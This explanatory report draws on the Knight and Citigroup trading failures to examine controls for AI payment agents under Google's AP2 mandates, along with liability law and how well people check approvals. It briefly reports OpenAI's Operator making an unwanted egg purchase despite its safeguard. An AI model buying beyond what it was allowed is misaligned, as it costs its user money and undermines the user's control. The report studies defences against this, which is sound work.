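Knight also had a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. The positions grew by nearly $2.5m a second on average, reaching about $6.65bn, so a connected limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. Even a $100m limit would have stopped it after about 40 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $7m.

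Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the fault while trading continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old program on those servers too.

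Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5m when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup's $444bn basket

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader who wanted to sell $58m of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444bn of shares in 349 stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial markets regulator, describes how the bank's systems handled the basket.

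The trader checked the total, but a data feed had failed and the system had replaced the missing price with −1. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

The trader then saw a warning box with 711 lines, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Without reading the whole list, the trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. One of the warnings should have shown the value of the basket, but instead showed that the value could not be found because market data was missing. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK".

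| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | $444bn |
| Hard limits on each stock's order | $248bn | $196bn |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspended by automatic checks during trading | $163bn | About $25bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | – | $1.4bn |

Because the trading program was designed to spread its sales over the day, it had sold little of the last $25bn when the trader cancelled the basket, 14 minutes after trading began. An index of European shares fell just over 4 percent in the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48m.

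The hard limits, which no trader could override, stopped more than half of the basket. But they applied to each stock separately, and the limit on value was $2bn per stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could reach almost $700bn without exceeding it. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4bn by 2022. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket, but it would not have caught a smaller, more ordinary error, because $4bn is nearly 69 times what the trader meant to sell.

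Another limit had become too loose. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when Covid-19 made markets volatile, the bank raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent, and it didn't review the change until after the 2022 incident. At 15 percent, the check suspended only eight of the orders.

Monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders while its members phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK's banking regulator, adds that another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader had found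 the mistake alone, when a risk screen showed that the desk's position was far from what it should have been.

Within two weeks, Citigroup had applied the $4bn basket limit in London, cut the limit for each stock to $250m and returned the price threshold to 5 percent. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6m.

### Limits, warnings, monitoring and stopping

The SEC's market access rule, *Rule 15c3-5*, has required automatic limits in the US since 2011. A broker must prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these limits itself, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

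The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, goes into more detail.

| Control | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 | The European rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | A $2m limit, not connected to trading | Stopped $248bn, but none covered the whole basket | Automatic blocks on orders that are too large or badly priced |
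| Warnings | 97 emails that staff didn't act on | 711 lines that one person could dismiss | A firm may submit a blocked order only exceptionally, after a check by its risk managers and approval by a named person |
| Monitoring | A screen with no limits or alerts | Two teams, neither of which warned the trader | Live monitoring by the trader and by independent staff, with alerts within five seconds |
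| Power to stop | No procedure | The trader cancelled after several attempts | Immediate cancellation of any or all open orders |

The European rules also require a limit on how many times a program can repeat the same strategy before it shuts down and waits for a person to restart it. Such a limit would have been well suited to Knight's fault, since the program kept filling the same orders. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, advises that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders.

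Only the hard limits and automatic suspensions stopped large sums in these two cases. Warnings and monitoring depended on someone noticing in time. They are still worth having, because a hard limit loose enough for normal business will let moderate mistakes through, and because a person looking at a screen stopped the last of the selling at Citigroup.

Rules don't guarantee that firms will have working controls. The market access rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. CMS's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that the FCA found that trading firms varied significantly in how well they complied with the European rules. These rules also have little track record with AI agents. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, cites a review that found that fully autonomous AI trading systems were not yet present in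 financial markets.

### One purchase by an AI agent

When a shopping agent makes a purchase, the shop or bank needs a way to tell that the agent's owner agreed to it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way to prove this, and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords. AP2 records the owner's permission in mandates, which state what the agent may buy or pay, how much it may spend and when the permission expires.

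AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase in which the user sets the conditions, then leaves the agent to buy a pair of gold sneakers.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The user | Approves two "open" mandates. One names the sneakers and the shop. The other allows that shop up to $200. Both expire after an hour. |
| Cart | The agent and the shop | The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents and the price, $199. |
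| Signature | The agent | Signs two "closed" mandates for this exact cart. |
| Payment | The user's wallet, the shop and its payment processor | Each checks the mandates it receives. The wallet releases a payment token, and the processor takes the money. |
| Record | The shop and the processor | Return signed receipts. |

The user approves the open mandates on a screen that runs ordinary code, with no AI model involved. The mandates contain a key that ties them to one agent, so another agent can't use them. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the cart, a short string calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the price or the shoes afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

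AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a possible attacker. The wallet and the shop must therefore check the mandates with ordinary code, even if they use AI for other work. This improves on OpenAI's Operator, whose built-in safeguard failed to stop it from buying eggs. Under AP2, a wallet should refuse to pay for eggs if the user has approved only sneakers.

AP2 also handles missing information better than Citigroup's system did. If a mandate contains a condition that the wallet or shop doesn't recognise, the check must fail. The shop can then bring the user back to approve the final cart. At Citigroup, a missing price hid the size of the order and let it continue.

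### Caps that add up

A mandate can allow repeated payments, such as one a month for a year, and set a budget for the total. The budget matters for the same reason as Citigroup's basket limit. Without one, an agent that can pay each of ten suppliers $500 can spend $5,000, and adding an eleventh supplier raises that to $5,500 even though nobody has changed a cap. Dakota, a payment company that offers its own agent mandates, doesn't let customers add a supplier unless the mandate has an overall ceiling.

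Dakota also counts scheduled payments against the budget before they go out. Otherwise, an agent with a $1,000 budget could schedule five payments of $400 while its balance still showed nothing spent. Knight's position limits left out orders that the firm had sent but not yet completed, and the European rules now require firms to count every order as soon as they send it.

A cap can also fail because of its units, much as Citigroup's order did. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the cap on a single payment in cents, so the $200 limit on the sneakers is written as 20000. But the example beside that definition has a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. The budget field has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. A developer who assumed cents and entered 100000 for a $1,000 budget might authorise $100,000. The user could catch this on the approval screen only if it showed the amount as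 the wallet will interpret it.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched a rival scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. In its original form, the user approves a purchase inside ChatGPT, and Stripe issues a token that lets the shop charge the user's card without seeing the card number.

| | AP2, version 0.2 | OpenAI and Stripe, as launched |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Per payment, with an optional total budget | A maximum amount for each token |
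| Expiry | Set in the mandate, ideally as short as the task allows | Set in the token |
| Approved sellers | One or more | One |
| Cancellation | Relies mainly on a short expiry | The token can be revoked |
| Refunds | The shop's return policy | The shop's return policy |

The two schemes provide similar protection for a single purchase. AP2 is better suited to an agent that shops while its owner is away, but cancellation is more important in that case. A user who approves an hour-long mandate and changes their mind ten minutes later needs a way to withdraw it before the agent buys.

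Mastercard worked with Google to develop a related system called Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to set and share a user's conditions, and Verifiable Intent as portable evidence of what the user approved. The alliance now has both systems and wants to prevent companies from developing incompatible versions.

### What a mandate leaves open

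Suppose a user asks an agent for shoes to wear to a wedding. The agent picks the gold sneakers, and the user glances at the screen and approves. The mandate would then produce these results:

| What the agent tries to do | Does the mandate allow it? | Does it suit the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the sneakers for $199 | Yes | No, they are wrong for a wedding |
| Buy the sneakers for $199 when they will be $120 tomorrow | Yes | No |
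| Buy smart shoes from the same shop for $150 | No | Yes |
| Buy the sneakers for $900 | No | No |

The mandate proves that the user gave permission to buy these sneakers, from this shop, for up to $200 within the hour, but not that the agent understood the request or made a sensible choice. AP2's specification explicitly does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Similarly, a mandate to buy metal cubes at any price up to $100 would not have stopped Anthropic's shopkeeping agent from reselling them at a loss.

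Basis risk applies here too, because the written conditions stand in for the user's wishes and can allow purchases the user doesn't want or block ones they do. Tighter conditions block more unwanted purchases but also more wanted ones. If the user had to specify the colour, material and heel height, the agent would save little work.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

The user usually bears the loss when an agent stays within its mandate, because payment law mainly protects people from payments they didn't authorise.

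In the United States, federal rules limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The wedding guest gave permission and received the sneakers. Under similar rules for debit cards, if a consumer lends someone a card and that person spends too much, the payments generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. Lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, and it isn't settled how they apply to software.

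UK and EU rules also require banks to refund unauthorised payments, but a payment counts as authorised if the payer consented to it. The rules let payers reclaim some card payments if they hadn't agreed to the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A $199 charge under a $200 cap would probably not qualify.

UK and EU shoppers have better protection under consumer law, which usually gives them 14 days to cancel an online purchase for any reason. They could return the sneakers, though they might have to pay the postage. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so an American would depend on the shop's policy, which in AP2's sample is 30 days. The UK and EU right normally excludes tickets for a fixed date, and one of AP2's own examples is an agent told to spend up to $1,000 on two concert tickets. Businesses don't have this right.

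The user might try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but success would depend on the contract and on proving that the agent was defective. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software but not purely financial losses.

AP2's overview raises the question of whether the user, the developer, the shop or the bank is accountable for an incorrect transaction. The protocol provides evidence for a dispute but doesn't determine who wins. Better evidence protects a user whose agent broke its conditions, but it also helps a shop or bank show that the user agreed to an unwanted purchase. Users may therefore win fewer disputes when the agent stayed within its conditions but chose badly.

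### Do people check what they approve?

Human approval would be a good defence against bad choices if people read what they approved. The Citigroup trader did not, but that is a single case. Larger studies also give reason for doubt, though none of them concerns payments.

Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million web browser security warnings in 2013. Chrome users continued past 70 percent of warnings that a site's connection might not be secure, while Firefox users continued past 33 percent of similar warnings. In both browsers, users continued past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fake sites. The two browsers may have had different kinds of users, but such large gaps suggest that a warning's type and design strongly affect whether people heed it.

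AI agents can ask for approval many times a day. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Separate company figures showed that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had apparently replaced approval with monitoring. Monitoring can work for code, which a programmer can often restore, but it is less suitable for a payment that nobody can reverse.

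People who approve almost every payment request may still be checking them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of them, and someone who clicked "yes" every time would approve 100 percent. To tell the two apart, a company could add 20 false requests that the payment system will never carry out. If the reviewer approves 12 of them, about 60 percent of real mistakes are probably getting through too.

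Requiring approval for fewer payments should help, because people can read a few requests more carefully than hundreds. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a month, totalling $20,000, and only 15 exceed $200. The company could require approval for those 15 and let the agent make the other 985 on its own. If the agent went wrong, those 985 payments could still cost as much as $197,000, at up to $200 each, so the company would also need a hard limit on the monthly total, perhaps $25,000, enforced by the wallet and not the agent.
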